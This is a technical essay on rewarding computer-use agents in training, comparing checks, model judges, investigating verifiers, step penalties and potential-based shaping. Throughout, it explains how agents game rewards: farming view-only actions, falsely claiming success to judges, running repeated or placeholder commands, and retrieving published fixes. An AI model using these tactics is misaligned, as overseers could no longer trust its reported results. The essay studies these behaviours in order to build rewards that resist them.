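The strict version wrongly rejects the third run, in which the agent did the task but the page was slow to show it. The loose version accepts that run but lets the agent unlock the help panel with any harmless change, such as saving an address. Both versions give 0.8 for cancelling the wrong order, because four of the five target words appear in the new line. A pass mark of 1.0 would remove the false credit in the last two runs but would also reject a real cancellation if the shop changed its wording.

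Both versions wrongly reject other successes. A task that should change nothing, such as sorting the orders or finding a delivery date, can never earn credit. They may also reject a successful edit if the page still displays "Saved" from an earlier one, because the repeated message adds no new line.

The repair also depends on which stored data the designer monitors. If the monitored data includes a log of visits to help pages, opening the panel counts as a state-changing action, and the sentence in the panel earns credit again.

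If the agent gets credit only for a specific change, in this case the status of order 1043 becoming "cancelled", it no longer gets false credit for opening the panel, saving an address or cancelling order 1044. But the stored data are then enough to confirm that the agent completed the task. Checking the visible text adds only whether the user would have seen the result, which matters when a page still displays "processing" after a successful cancellation.

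## The case for letting a model judge the result

Checks on requests, stored data and visible text all require a designer to define success in advance. One status field is enough for order 1043, but no field holds the answer to a task such as "find a quiet hotel near the station and summarise its reviews", and many results would satisfy the user. A model judge can score such a task from the instruction and a record of the run. It also works on live websites, where the designer cannot read the database.

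A judge can also assess a sentence's meaning, which the word-counting reward for order 1043 could not. A capable language model can distinguish the general rule in the help panel, "Once an order has been cancelled, refunds take five days", from a report of an event, "Order 1043 has been cancelled".

Hand-written checks also go out of date and reject successful runs that take an unusual form. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, reviewed 650 tasks from an older web benchmark and found that 47% were no longer possible or had outdated reference routes. Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025), in *AGENTREWARDBENCH*, compared the official rules of five web benchmarks with expert labels and found that the rules accepted only 55.9% of the runs that the experts considered successful. In one case, a rule required the answer "Acadia National Park" and rejected a full sentence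 that named the park.

Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, found the same problem in OSWorld-Verified. Two annotators reviewed the runs that the scripts had marked as failures and agreed that 34 of them, about a fifth, were successes. One agent had to name a photo after the mountain in it and saved it as "Mount Huashan.jpg", but the script accepted only names such as "Huashan Mountain.jpg". The annotators also checked every run the scripts had passed and found no false positives. The errors they found on this benchmark were therefore all false negatives, which usually do less damage in training than false positives. The reasons to replace the scripts with a judge are the successes they miss and the tasks for which nobody can write a script.

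### How WebJudge reads a run

Early judges read either too little or too much. Autonomous Evaluation looks only at the last screenshot, so it can miss a filter the agent set ten steps earlier. The judge for WebVoyager, a benchmark on live websites, reads many screenshots at once, along with the agent's final answer. On a long run, it can easily overlook the important screenshot, and the final answer may be false.

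Xue and colleagues designed WebJudge to avoid both problems. It works in three steps:

1. A model reads the task and lists its key points, such as the location and minimum rating of a restaurant.
2. The model describes each screenshot and rates its relevance to the task from 1 to 5. WebJudge keeps those that reach a threshold.
3. The model receives the task, the key points, the selected screenshots and the list of actions, and returns "success" or "failure".

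WebJudge leaves out the agent's final answer because agents often claim to have met requirements they missed.

To test WebJudge, the researchers ran six agents on 300 tasks across 136 live websites. At least two people labelled each run, and a third settled disagreements. Using OpenAI's o4-mini, WebJudge agreed with the human labels on 85.7% of runs on average. Using the same model, WebVoyager's judge agreed on 78.7%. WebVoyager's judge and Autonomous Evaluation became much less accurate as runs grew longer, while WebJudge's agreement stayed fairly high even at 80 actions.

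### Repeated votes and reference screens

ZeroGUI requires a unanimous vote, which makes approval harder to obtain. According to Cui and colleagues, the system gives the judge only screenshots, not the agent's text, which may contain false claims.

Suppose a judge wrongly approves 20% of failed runs and wrongly rejects 10% of successful ones. If the errors in three queries are independent, a unanimous vote changes the rates as follows:

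false positives = 0.2³ = 0.8%

false negatives = 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1%

This trade usually suits training, but the errors are unlikely to be independent because all three queries use the same model and screenshots. Voting removes only random mistakes. If a faulty page displays "Order 1043 has been cancelled" without saving the change, the model will probably approve the result all three times, since the screenshots don't show whether the change was saved.

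*GSAR* gives the judge a picture of the correct result. The system takes the last screenshot of a successful run and numbers the elements on it. To find them, it uses the accessibility tree, a text outline of the interface that screen readers use. A model picks the elements that matter to the task, and the system marks them on the screenshot. During training, the judge compares this reference with the agent's current screen and reads the list of past actions.

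The reference compensates for a weakness of that list. According to *GSAR*, judges that rely on past actions often give false positives, because similar-looking screens can represent different outcomes. For order 1043, the system could mark the line "Order 1043 has been cancelled" on the reference. A page with the help panel open lacks that line, so the judge has a concrete reason to reject it.

*GSAR* reports over 90% accuracy on a test set of more than 300 recorded runs from AndroidWorld. The method needs a successful example for each task, and people had to complete some of the harder tasks by hand to supply one. The marked regions cover only what matters to the task, so they would not direct the judge's attention to another order that the agent cancelled by mistake.

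### How the Universal Verifier scores a run

Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, describe a more elaborate judge from Microsoft Research, called the Universal Verifier. Its main steps are:

1. Write a rubric from the task alone, with points for each criterion.
2. Rate how relevant each screenshot is to each criterion, and keep the most relevant few for every criterion.
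3. Extract the evidence from those screenshots and drop criteria that turn out not to apply.
4. Score the rubric once from the agent's actions and text, then again with the screenshots, which take precedence over the agent's claims.
5. Look for side effects that the user did not request.
6. Decide separately whether a reasonable user would consider the task done.

The verifier writes the rubric before it is given the agent's run. An earlier version wrote the rubric and scored the run in one model call, and it fitted the criteria to whatever the agent had done. For a similar reason, CUA-Gym uses one model to build a task and another to write its reward. Rosset and colleagues attribute roughly half of the verifier's improvement during development to better rubrics.

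A bad rubric can also reject good work. One task was to find a live music event on Eventbrite and then songs by its performers on Spotify. An early rubric included points for ticket prices and web links that the user had not requested, so the agent got 5 of 9 points and failed. Without those criteria, the same run got 5 of 6 and passed.

Scoring the rubric twice helps catch invented facts. In one run, the agent reported that an image-captioning model had improved a benchmark score by 6.2%, while the paper on its screen gave 2.8%. If the verifier looked at the screenshots from the start, it might supply evidence for a claim itself and fail to detect that the agent had none.

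The rubric produces a process score:

process score = points earned / points available on the criteria that apply

For example, a user asked for the cost of a window seat on direct flights between Singapore and Langkawi. The agent earned full marks for searching (2 of 2) and for finding direct flights (7 of 7), but only 1 of 4 for the seat price, so its process score was 10/13. If no direct flights had existed, the seat-price criterion would not have counted and the score would have been 9/9.

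The outcome score is either yes or no. It differs from the process score mainly when something outside the agent's control blocks the task. Suppose the shop refuses to cancel order 1043 because it has already shipped, and the agent reports this clearly. The process score can be 1.0, but the outcome is a failure because the order is still active. Rewarding only the process score might teach the agent to stop at the first obstacle and report it. To discourage this, the rubric deducts points when an agent gives up after a single failed attempt.

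The side-effect step covers actions that the rubric could not list in advance. One user asked an agent to compare the shipping costs of a coolant sensor at two shops, and the agent put the sensor in a cart. A judge that checked only whether the comparison was right would have missed this. The verifier can find such an action only if it appears in the recorded steps or screenshots, whereas a before-and-after comparison of the database lists every change in the monitored tables.

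### How often the judges are wrong

Lù and colleagues tested 12 judges on AgentRewardBench, a collection of 1,302 runs by four models on five web benchmarks. Experts labelled every run. The main measure was precision, the share of runs approved by the judge that the experts also considered successful. The best judge, GPT-4o reading the final page's accessibility tree, reached 69.8%, so about three in ten of its approvals were wrong. The benchmarks' own rules reached 83.8%.

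Some judges accepted what the agent wrote as true. In one run, an agent tried several times to apply a search filter, failed, then wrote that it had succeeded. The judge repeated the claim and approved the run. In another, a user asked the agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. The agent only added the right cereal to the cart, but the judge wrote that the agent had bought it.

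These results are from early 2025. Xue and colleagues later reported 82.0% precision for WebJudge with o4-mini on the same benchmark, close to the precision of the official rules. This was partly due to strict grading. For one agent on WebArena, experts counted 55.1% of runs as successful, while WebJudge counted 33.3%.

The expert labels are also open to dispute. A reviewer working with Rosset and colleagues examined 30 AgentRewardBench runs labeled "success" and rejected the label on eight. In one of those eight, the task asked for the item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, but the agent chose one with a phone screenshot.

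Rosset and colleagues built their own test set, CUAVerifierBench, from two groups of runs by Fara-7B, a small Microsoft model. In-house experts labelled 140 runs, and annotators managed by Browserbase, which employs one of the paper's authors, labelled another 106. In the paper's summary, the researchers report a false positive rate "near zero" for the Universal Verifier, at least 45% for WebVoyager's judge and at least 22% for WebJudge.

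By default, the Universal Verifier uses GPT-5.2, WebVoyager's judge uses GPT-4o and WebJudge uses o4-mini. Because these models differ, the researchers also ran the other two judges on GPT-5.2. In a separate experiment on the in-house runs, they tried the Universal Verifier on older models. The table gives the error rates for outcomes (FP = false positives, FN = false negatives).

| Judge | Model | In-house FP | In-house FN | Browserbase FP | Browserbase FN |
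|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 60% | 12% |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 40% | 12% |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 26% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-4o | 36% | 12% | not reported | not reported |
| Universal Verifier | o4-mini | 15% | 25% | not reported | not reported |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 8% | 31% |

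On the in-house runs, the newer model accounts for most of the difference in false positives. Switching to it alone cut WebVoyager's false positive rate from 45% to 10%, which is 35 of the 44 points that separated WebVoyager from the Universal Verifier. When the Universal Verifier ran on GPT-4o, it wrongly approved 36% of failures.

Rosset and colleagues conclude that the Universal Verifier's advantage comes from its design and not from the model. This is fairer as a claim about overall accuracy, because running the rivals on GPT-5.2 made them approve fewer failures but also reject many more successes, up to 57% for WebJudge. On the same model, the Universal Verifier approved fewer failures than either rival, and on the in-house runs it also rejected fewer successes.

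A trainer should expect a worse result than the test's 1% figure, for three reasons. The researchers repeatedly measured the verifier on the in-house runs while developing it. Only about 59 of those runs were failures, so a single wrong approval changes the rate by 1.7 percentage points. All the runs also came from one small agent, whose mistakes may be easier to spot than a stronger agent's.

The Browserbase runs are a better test, but their labels favour the Universal Verifier. Annotators first judged each run without the verifier's verdict, then read it and could revise their labels. The comparison uses the revised labels. Against the original labels, the verifier's false-positive rate was still only 5%, but it rejected 62% of the runs that the annotators had considered successful. Some of the revisions were clearly right. One annotator approved an agent's choice of a used Porsche, then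 changed the label after reading in the verdict that the same list included a cheaper match.

The claim that the verifier agrees with people as often as they agree with each other also depends on which labels are used. Cohen's kappa, the usual measure of agreement, is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. With the second set of labels, made after the annotators saw the verifier's verdict, kappa for outcomes was 0.58 between the verifier and the annotators and 0.53 among the annotators. With the labels made before they saw the verdict, the figures were 0.39 and 0.57.

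AgentRewardBench's precision and CUAVerifierBench's false-positive rate measure different things. About 16% of the Browserbase runs succeeded. In 100 such runs, the verifier would approve about 11 of the 16 successes (69%) and about 7 of the 84 failures (8%). Its precision would be 11/18, or about 61%, below the 69.8% of the best judge that Lù and colleagues tested. False approvals lower precision most early in training, when an agent rarely succeeds.

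### Letting the verifier investigate

A screenshot may not show whether a program saved a file, changed a setting or left a process running in the background, and getting better at reading screenshots doesn't help a model judge with what they omit. An investigating verifier is a model judge that can check for these things by acting in the environment after the run.

Cui and colleagues built an investigating verifier called VAGEN. Before it starts, another model summarises the agent's steps. The summary keeps what was on the screen and what the agent did, but drops its plans and reasoning, which may be mistaken. The verifier then has four tools:

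- opening any screenshot from the run;
- running shell commands, for example to inspect a file;
- running Python code;
- operating the interface with the same actions as the agent.

On phones, it has only the first and last of these.

The verifier's instructions set out three stages. It first tries to decide from the summary and the last screenshot. If they are inconclusive, it opens earlier screenshots. If it still can't decide, it investigates the system, and it should try low-risk checks before clicking. It stops as soon as it has enough evidence and returns a verdict with low, medium or high confidence.

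In one example, a user asked an agent to turn on Ubuntu's "Do Not Disturb" mode. The agent opened the right panel and clicked, but the panel closed, leaving only the desktop visible. The agent then claimed success. The verifier checked the earlier screenshots, which showed that the switch was off before the click but didn't show its state afterwards. It reopened the panel, found the switch still off, confirmed this with shell commands and correctly reported a failure.

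The main test used 361 tasks from OSWorld-Verified and runs by two agents, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the much weaker UI-TARS-1.5-7B. Every judge ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which avoids the problem with CUAVerifierBench's default comparison. The table shows each judge's accuracy against the human-corrected labels. ProRe, another investigating system, uses one model to plan the checks and a second to carry them out.

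| Judge | Claude's runs | UI-TARS's runs |
|---|---|---|
| Last screenshot only (DigiRL) | 73.8% | 79.8% |
| Screenshots from the last 15 steps (ZeroGUI) | 83.7% | 86.7% |
| ProRe | 87.3% | 88.4% |
| VAGEN | 92.9% | 93.4% |

The published figures imply that VAGEN wrongly approved about 11% of Claude's failed runs, compared with about 25% for ZeroGUI. Part of this gain comes from letting VAGEN investigate with tools that act in the environment. Removing all of those tools lowered its accuracy on Claude's runs from 83.1% to 78.5%, measured against the benchmark's scripts. Removing only the ability to operate the interface lowered it to 79.4%, and removing only shell commands and Python lowered it to 82.0%.

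Cui and colleagues argue that verifying a task is easier than doing it, because a verifier can check a purchase on the order page without repeating the search and payment. As evidence, they report that Claude completed 55.9% of the tasks as an agent but judged 83.1% of runs correctly. These percentages are not directly comparable, because a judge that approved everything would be right on 55.9% of the same runs. The verifier's gain over that baseline is 27 points.

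The training result is more useful for choosing a reward. The researchers trained UI-TARS-1.5-7B by GRPO on about 6,000 synthetic desktop tasks, with 16 attempts at each, and changed only the judge that supplied the reward. On OSWorld-Verified, the untrained agent completed 22.4% of tasks, the one trained with ProRe 30.5% and the one trained with VAGEN 34.3%. The agent trained with the more accurate judge therefore did better. The paper does not report how VAGEN's error rate changed during training, and that rate could rise if agents learn to mislead the judge that rewards them.

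### What each judge would see on order 1043

Suppose the agent opens the help panel and stops. The last screenshot shows "Order 1043, processing" above the sentence about refunds. A screenshot judge should reject this run because the status has not changed, but the similarity reward would give it 1.0.

The result is harder to judge if the agent scrolls until the order line is off the screen and then writes "I have cancelled order 1043". A judge that sees only the last screenshot can't check the order's status and may accept the message as true. WebJudge ignores the message and would probably select an earlier screenshot that shows the order as "processing".

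An investigating verifier would reload the order page, read the status and perhaps look for a refund in the customer's account. If the designer allows it, the verifier could also request the record through the shop's API. The table compares what the two kinds of judge would probably decide, assuming that the screenshot judge can read the whole run and that the investigating verifier looks up the order.

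| Run | Screenshot judge | Investigating verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Opens the help panel | Rejects | Rejects |
| Stops at an "Are you sure?" box | May approve, as with the cereal | Rejects |
| Page says "cancelled", but the server saved nothing | Approves | Rejects |
| Cancels 1043, but the page says "processing" until someone reloads it | Rejects | Approves |
| Cancels 1043 and 1044 | Rejects if it notices the extra clicks | Rejects if it checks other orders |

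VAGEN might not look up the order in the third run. It is instructed to stop once the last screenshot gives clear evidence, and "Order 1043 has been cancelled" looks clear. The rule saves work by skipping the lookup when the screen seems conclusive, even if the screen is wrong. A designer could require at least one lookup for any task that should change stored data.

The last run is difficult for both judges because neither has a complete list of changes. The Universal Verifier's side-effect step would help, since the agent's clicks on order 1044 are in the record. If a fault in the shop itself cancelled the second order, the screenshots might not show the cancellation, but a fixed database check would still find it.

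### The cost of a verdict

WebJudge makes one model call for each screenshot and two more for the key points and the verdict, so a run with 47 screenshots takes 49 calls. The Universal Verifier used 65 calls on a run of the same length with three criteria. Most of these calls rate or examine screenshots and can run in parallel. A smaller model can do the rating.

Xue and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters to select the screenshots, which cuts the calls to a large model to two per run, however long the run is. With o4-mini making the final decision, this version's verdicts matched human judgments on 87.0% of runs, slightly more than the original's. Part of the smaller model's training data came from three of the six agents in the test, but this version also did well on the other three.

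VAGEN averaged 17.4 steps and 11.9 images for each of Claude's runs it judged, compared with 14.1 images for ZeroGUI and 24.2 for ProRe. It therefore uses fewer images than a judge that relies only on screenshots, but it generates more text and needs the agent's virtual machine to keep running until the judging is done.

Judging takes much more compute during training, where 16 attempts at each of 6,000 tasks produce 96,000 runs to judge. At VAGEN's average of 15.3 steps for UI-TARS's runs, that is about 1.5 million steps. At 65 calls per run, the Universal Verifier would need about 6.2 million calls. A database check takes far less compute once someone has written it, so judges are easiest to justify for tasks where such a check is impossible or would serve only a few runs.

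### When the verifier changes the evidence

A verifier that can click can also alter what it is supposed to judge. Suppose it opens the page for order 1043 to read the status, which is next to a "Cancel order" button. A misplaced click could cancel the order. The next screenshot would show "cancelled", and the verifier might approve a run in which the agent did nothing. VAGEN made this kind of mistake in the "Do Not Disturb" example, where it opened the power menu before it found the notification panel.

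Cui and colleagues want to judge the same run several times and take a majority vote, but a verifier that changes the virtual machine's state during one vote could affect the next. Restoring the machine between votes is slow, and repeating the agent's actions may lead to a different state. They therefore tell the verifier to only read, for example by viewing a file or a web page, and use a second model to check that it complies. Accuracy was only slightly lower without this restriction, which suggests that the verifier seldom changed important evidence.

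An instruction is weaker than a technical barrier, and the researchers recommend a sandbox with limited permissions. For order 1043, the verifier could sign in with an account that can view orders but not change them. In a training environment, the designer could also copy the shop when the agent stops and let the verifier investigate the copy.

A verifier can change data just by looking at it. For example, opening a message can make a mail program mark it as read. If the reward also compares copies of the database from before and after the run, the designer should take the second copy before the verifier starts. Otherwise the reward could count the verifier's changes as the agent's.

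## The case for penalising actions that only change the view

Network checks, database comparisons, visibility tests and model judges all help to decide whether a run succeeded. A designer can also penalise the actions that agents use to game that decision. Opening a panel, scrolling or clicking a blank margin cannot cancel an order, for example, so the designer subtracts a small amount from the reward for each one.

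If an agent collects reward by repeating actions that only change the view, a penalty larger than the reward from each action removes the incentive to repeat them. The penalty also gives shorter runs a higher score than longer ones with the same result, so the agent learns to waste fewer steps.

### What the cost does to order 1043

Suppose the reward pays for increases in the text-similarity score. To game it, the agent takes three view-only actions: it scrolls down, opens the help menu and opens the panel about refunds. The score rises from 0.4 to 1.0, a gain of 0.6. An honest agent takes six view-only actions to find the cancellation form, then cancels the order. It also gains 0.6. If each view-only action costs c and cancelling costs nothing, the totals are:

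gaming = 0.6 − 3c

honest work = 0.6 − 6c

| Cost c | Gaming | Honest work | Doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.15 | 0.15 | −0.30 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 0 | −0.60 | 0 |

With a penalty of c on every step, an honest run's total reward turns negative above c = 0.1 and a gaming run's only above c = 0.2, so no value of c makes gaming unrewarding while still rewarding honest work. Any penalty above zero also favours gaming, because it takes fewer steps. For example, in a group of four attempts with one gaming run, one honest run and two that do nothing, the gaming and honest runs both get an advantage of +1 without a penalty. At c = 0.05, the gaming run gets +1.35 and the honest run +0.58.

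A small penalty does not stop the farming either. If the agent closes and reopens the panel four more times, it takes 11 view-only actions and gains 3.0, for a net score of 2.45 at c = 0.05. Each extra cycle gains 0.6 and loses 2c to the penalty, so repeating it raises the score as long as c is below 0.3. At c = 0.3, the honest run scores −1.2.

The penalty works better when the score already favours real work. Under the F1 version of the reward, opening the panel gains only 0.09, while cancelling the order gains 0.50. At c = 0.05, the three-step trick scores −0.06, the honest run scores 0.20, and every extra cycle loses 0.01. If the reward instead depends on the order's stored status, the honest run scores 1 − 6c and the trick scores −3c. Honest work then beats doing nothing whenever c is below about 0.17. But the trick already earns no reward under the status check, so the penalty only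 helps to shorten runs.

### Detecting actions that change nothing

To charge for an action, the trainer has to classify it. A program can take a screenshot and copy the stored data before and after each action, then compare them:

| Display | Stored data | Kind of action |
|---|---|---|
| Changed | Unchanged | View-only |
| Unchanged | Unchanged | No-effect |
| Changed or unchanged | Changed | State-changing |

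Comparing the DOM is a useful addition to comparing screenshots, but a poor substitute for it. Scrolling often leaves the page's elements and text unchanged, so a program that compares only the DOM would classify it as having no effect. A script can also update a hidden element without altering the display. The DOM is most helpful for explaining why two screenshots differ. For example, if the only text that changed belongs to a clock, the program can ignore the difference.

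Clocks, animations and adverts change the screen whatever the agent does. One answer is to ignore small differences, but size is a bad guide. On a screen of 1920 × 1080 pixels, a clock of 100 × 30 pixels covers 0.14% of the area, while a tick box of 20 × 20 pixels covers 0.02%. A threshold that ignores the clock also ignores the tick box. It is safer to find the areas that move on their own:

1. Wait for the page to finish loading.
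2. Take several screenshots without acting, and mark every area that differs between them.
3. Let the agent act, wait again and take another screenshot.
4. Compare the unmarked areas.

This misses a banner that changes every ten seconds if step 2 lasts only two seconds. It also misses real effects inside a marked area. If the server is slow, the program may take the last screenshot before the effect appears. In a training environment, the designer can stop the clock and switch off animations. The designer can also run two copies of the application, let the agent act in one and leave the other alone for the same time. Apart from random variation, any difference between the copies comes from the action. This comparison also rules out changes that a scheduled job makes to the stored data, but it roughly doubles the computing resources needed to run the environment.

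Some necessary actions still seem to have no effect, such as picking a colour before drawing. Waiting for a page to load changes nothing by itself, but clicking too early may fail.

The program should identify repeats by comparing the results of actions rather than the commands. An agent that scrolls down a long list five times repeats a command but sees five different screens, while one that alternates between opening a panel and scrolling may keep returning to the same screens without ever giving the same command twice in a row. The program can store a fingerprint of the display and the data after each action, and count a repeat when the run returns to a combination it has already reached.

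### Penalties on command lines and in code

Four training systems use related penalties, two for code and command lines and two for interfaces. None of them singles out view-only actions.

Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Lean4AgenticRL*, trained language models to repair software and work at a command line. Each run gets an outcome reward of 1 or −1. Each stage of the work, such as reproducing a bug, gets a stage reward of 1 or −1, which depends partly on a model judge. An agent could mislead that judge with rituals, for instance by rerunning the same test to look as if it were fixing and retrying. The researchers therefore added a step penalty of 0 or −1, which code assigns without a judge. It applies to:

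- the third run in a row of the same command;
- commands that do nothing or only wait;
- shell commands that only print fixed text;
- scripts that only print fixed text;
- a step, other than the last, in which the agent takes no action;
- rerunning a command within a stage when no tool call has modified the environment.

The three rewards combine as follows:

base = outcome + w × stage, where w is 0.5 for a successful run and 0.2 for a failed one

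step reward = base, if the step penalty is 0

step reward = the smaller of −1 and base, if the step penalty is −1

Because the formula takes the smaller value, the penalty cannot add reward. When both the run and the stage succeed, it cuts a step's reward from 1.5 to −1. When both fail, the base reward is already −1.2, so the penalty changes nothing.

The trainer compares each step with the other steps in the same stage across the group. Suppose a stage contains four steps, all from successful runs, and one step repeats a command. The rewards are 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 and −1, so the repeated command gets an advantage of −1.73 and the other steps each get +0.58. Training can therefore discourage one step in a good run without discouraging the rest.

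The stage rewards and penalties apply only when no attempt in the group passes or at least 75% do. The researchers chose these groups because outcome rewards alone provide a weaker learning signal there. If ten of a group's 32 attempts pass, the group gets only the outcome reward, and repeated commands are not penalised.

Removing the step penalty lowered the score on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software problems, from 56.0% to 49.4% after 30 training steps. Repeated commands rose by 66.8% compared with the untrained model, whereas they almost disappeared under the full reward. Wang and colleagues report that without the penalty, the model quickly learned to game the judge with printed text, placeholder commands and repeated reading. This is direct evidence that training can teach an agent to raise its score from a judge with actions that achieve nothing. However, the experiment used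 text commands, which a program can parse directly, and did not test agents that operate screens.

In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) used a narrower penalty for coding agents. A monitor checks the log of each run for known shortcuts, such as opening the web page that contains the published fix. A match triggers a penalty on the tokens (the units of text the model produces) to reduce the reward for behaviour that depends on the shortcut. The method section gives no formula or size for the penalty. After each training interval, an AI reviewer inspects new runs for shortcuts the monitor does not yet cover, and recurring ones are added to the monitor's list.

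Like view-only actions, many of these shortcuts only read information. But a coding agent has to read a lot, and the monitor allows ordinary reading. An analysis before the monitor was added found that only 4.32% of runs retrieved a ready-made solution. Those runs passed the tests 72.34% of the time, compared with 59.99% for all runs, so the reward would have favoured them without the monitor.

The table gives averages over three sets of software problems. The last row is the sum of the two above it.

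| Runs | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed using a monitored shortcut | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Passed without one | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed in total | 68.79% | 61.09% |

The total pass rate fell while the share of apparently honest passes rose by half. A designer who looked only at the pass rate would have concluded that the monitor made the agent worse. However, the same monitor classifies passes as honest, so a shortcut it cannot detect would be counted as honest in the second row.

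### Penalties on interfaces

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning GUI Grounding with Spatial Reasoning from Visual Feedback*, trained a model called GUI-Cursor to find a named element on a screenshot. The model moves a virtual cursor, looks at the new picture, and either moves again or stops. Its reward is:

reward = position reward − 0.2 × (number of penalties that apply)

The position reward is between 1 and 2 if the cursor ends inside the target, and below 1 otherwise. One of the four penalties applies if the model chooses the same coordinates more than once. The trainer applies it only once per run, so further repeats add no penalty. A single penalty is enough here because moving the cursor earns no reward by itself, and training allows only four moves. Under the reward for order 1043, a single penalty of 0.2 would not stop an agent that earns 0.6 each time it reopens the panel.

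Without the repeat penalty, the share of cases in which the model moved more than once rose from 9.4% to 16.6% on ScreenSpot-Pro, a test with large and crowded screens. Late in training, the number of moves grew sharply and became unstable. Accuracy was also lower. When Zhao and colleagues instead removed the penalty for stopping outside the target, the model almost always stopped after one move. A penalty for wasted steps may therefore need to be paired with one for stopping too soon.

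The comparison concerns finding elements, so it does not measure what the repeat penalty does to an agent that has to complete whole tasks. Shi, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *MobileGUI-RL*, tested a reward on whole tasks in phone apps. They charge for length in general, whatever the actions change:

success: base reward × e^(−λn), kept between a lower and an upper limit

failure: −β × (1 − n/N)

Here n is the number of steps, N is the maximum, and λ and β set the strength of the two effects. For example, let the base reward be 1, λ = 0.05, β = 0.5 and N = 25, and ignore the limits. The reward for a success is then 0.74 after 6 steps and 0.55 after 12. The reward for a failure is −0.40 after 5 steps and −0.10 after 20.

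Multiplying has an advantage over subtracting a penalty for each step, because a long success still earns more than any failure. With subtraction, the honest run on order 1043 scored below zero at c = 0.15. But the formula cannot correct a mistake by the vision-language model that judges success from the last few screenshots. If the model approved the three-step trick, the trick would earn 0.86, while the honest run, which takes seven steps including the cancellation, would earn 0.70.

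The failure term should stop agents from giving up early, but it also gives an agent that expects to fail an incentive to add useless steps, because they reduce its loss. In the example, 15 extra waits after step 5 reduce the loss by 0.30. Shi and colleagues do not report this behaviour. A penalty for actions that have no effect would counter it.

On AndroidWorld, the full reward gave success rates of 30.0% for a model with 7 billion parameters and 44.8% for one with 32 billion. A plain reward of 1 or 0 gave 23.5% and 35.5%. Since the plain reward removed both the discount for length and the penalty for early failure, the comparison does not separate their effects. The gain may also have little to do with preventing reward hacking. When every attempt in a group succeeds, a plain reward gives them all an advantage of zero, but the discount for length still provides a training signal if their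 lengths differ. Dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small differences. If one of four successes takes 6 steps and the others take 7, the shorter run gets an advantage of +1.73, the same as a single success among three failures.

### Potential-based shaping

A designer can stop the farming without charging for actions at all. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that a certain kind of extra reward leaves the best policies unchanged. It starts from a potential Φ, which gives each state a number, such as how close the agent seems to be to its goal. When an action moves the agent from state s to state s′, the extra reward is:

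F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The discount factor γ, at most 1, makes later rewards count slightly less. Suppose Φ is the similarity score for order 1043, the agent opens the panel and then closes it, and the three states are s₀, s₁ and s₂. The discounted total is:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] = γ²Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₀)

The two terms for the open panel cancel. With γ = 1, opening earns 1.0 − 0.4 = +0.6, closing earns 0.4 − 1.0 = −0.6, and the cycle earns nothing. With γ = 0.99, it loses about 0.008. The same cancellation works for a run of any length T, because every state between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

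total = γᵀΦ(last state) − Φ(first state)

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cautions that a single step in the cycle can still have a positive reward. The agent gains nothing from the full cycle, but a trainer that credited each action only with its immediate reward would reinforce opening the panel.

The last state does not cancel. An agent that opens the panel and stops keeps 1.0 − 0.4 = 0.6. For runs that end, the theorem therefore needs a further condition, which *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) states: the potential of every final state must be zero. The final step then takes back whatever the potential had added. With γ = 1, the totals are:

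| Run | Final potential kept | Final potential set to zero | Set to zero, plus 1 if the stored status is "cancelled" | Set to zero, plus the final similarity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the panel and stops | 0.6 | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| Opens and closes the panel | 0 | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0 |
| Cancels order 1043 | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Does nothing | 0 | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0 |

The last column shows why a wrong final score still rewards the agent. By the theorem, shaping preserves whatever behaviour the original reward favours, including behaviour it favours by mistake. If the original reward counts the open panel as a success, shaping does not correct that error.

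Correct shaping has no effect on a GRPO trainer that adds up each run's rewards, because it adds the same −0.4 to every attempt at the task and subtracting the group's mean removes it. The trainer can benefit from shaping only if it credits individual steps with the rewards that follow them.

A flat penalty per action has no such guarantee. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) warns that an arbitrary extra reward can change which policy is best. For order 1043, a penalty of 0.15 per action makes doing nothing better than honest work. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes a method that reduces the extra rewards during training until they no longer affect the best policy. Shrinking the penalty in the same way would eventually protect honest work, but it would also make gaming worthwhile again.

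### Tasks that need reading

Many tasks consist almost entirely of view-only actions. If a user asks when order 1043 will arrive, the agent has to open pages and scroll without changing anything. Suppose this takes eight view-only actions, each with a penalty of c, and a correct answer earns 1. Careful reading then scores 1 − 8c. An agent that answers "tomorrow" without looking might be right 30% of the time and score 0.3 on average, so guessing is the better policy once c exceeds 0.0875.

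A penalty can also discourage an agent from checking its work. Suppose the agent changes a delivery address, and reopening the record to check takes two view-only actions. At c = 0.05 per action, the check incurs a penalty of 0.10. If 5% of edits go wrong and the check always lets the agent repair them, checking adds 0.05 to the expected reward before the penalty. The agent would learn to skip the check, although most users would gladly wait for two more clicks.

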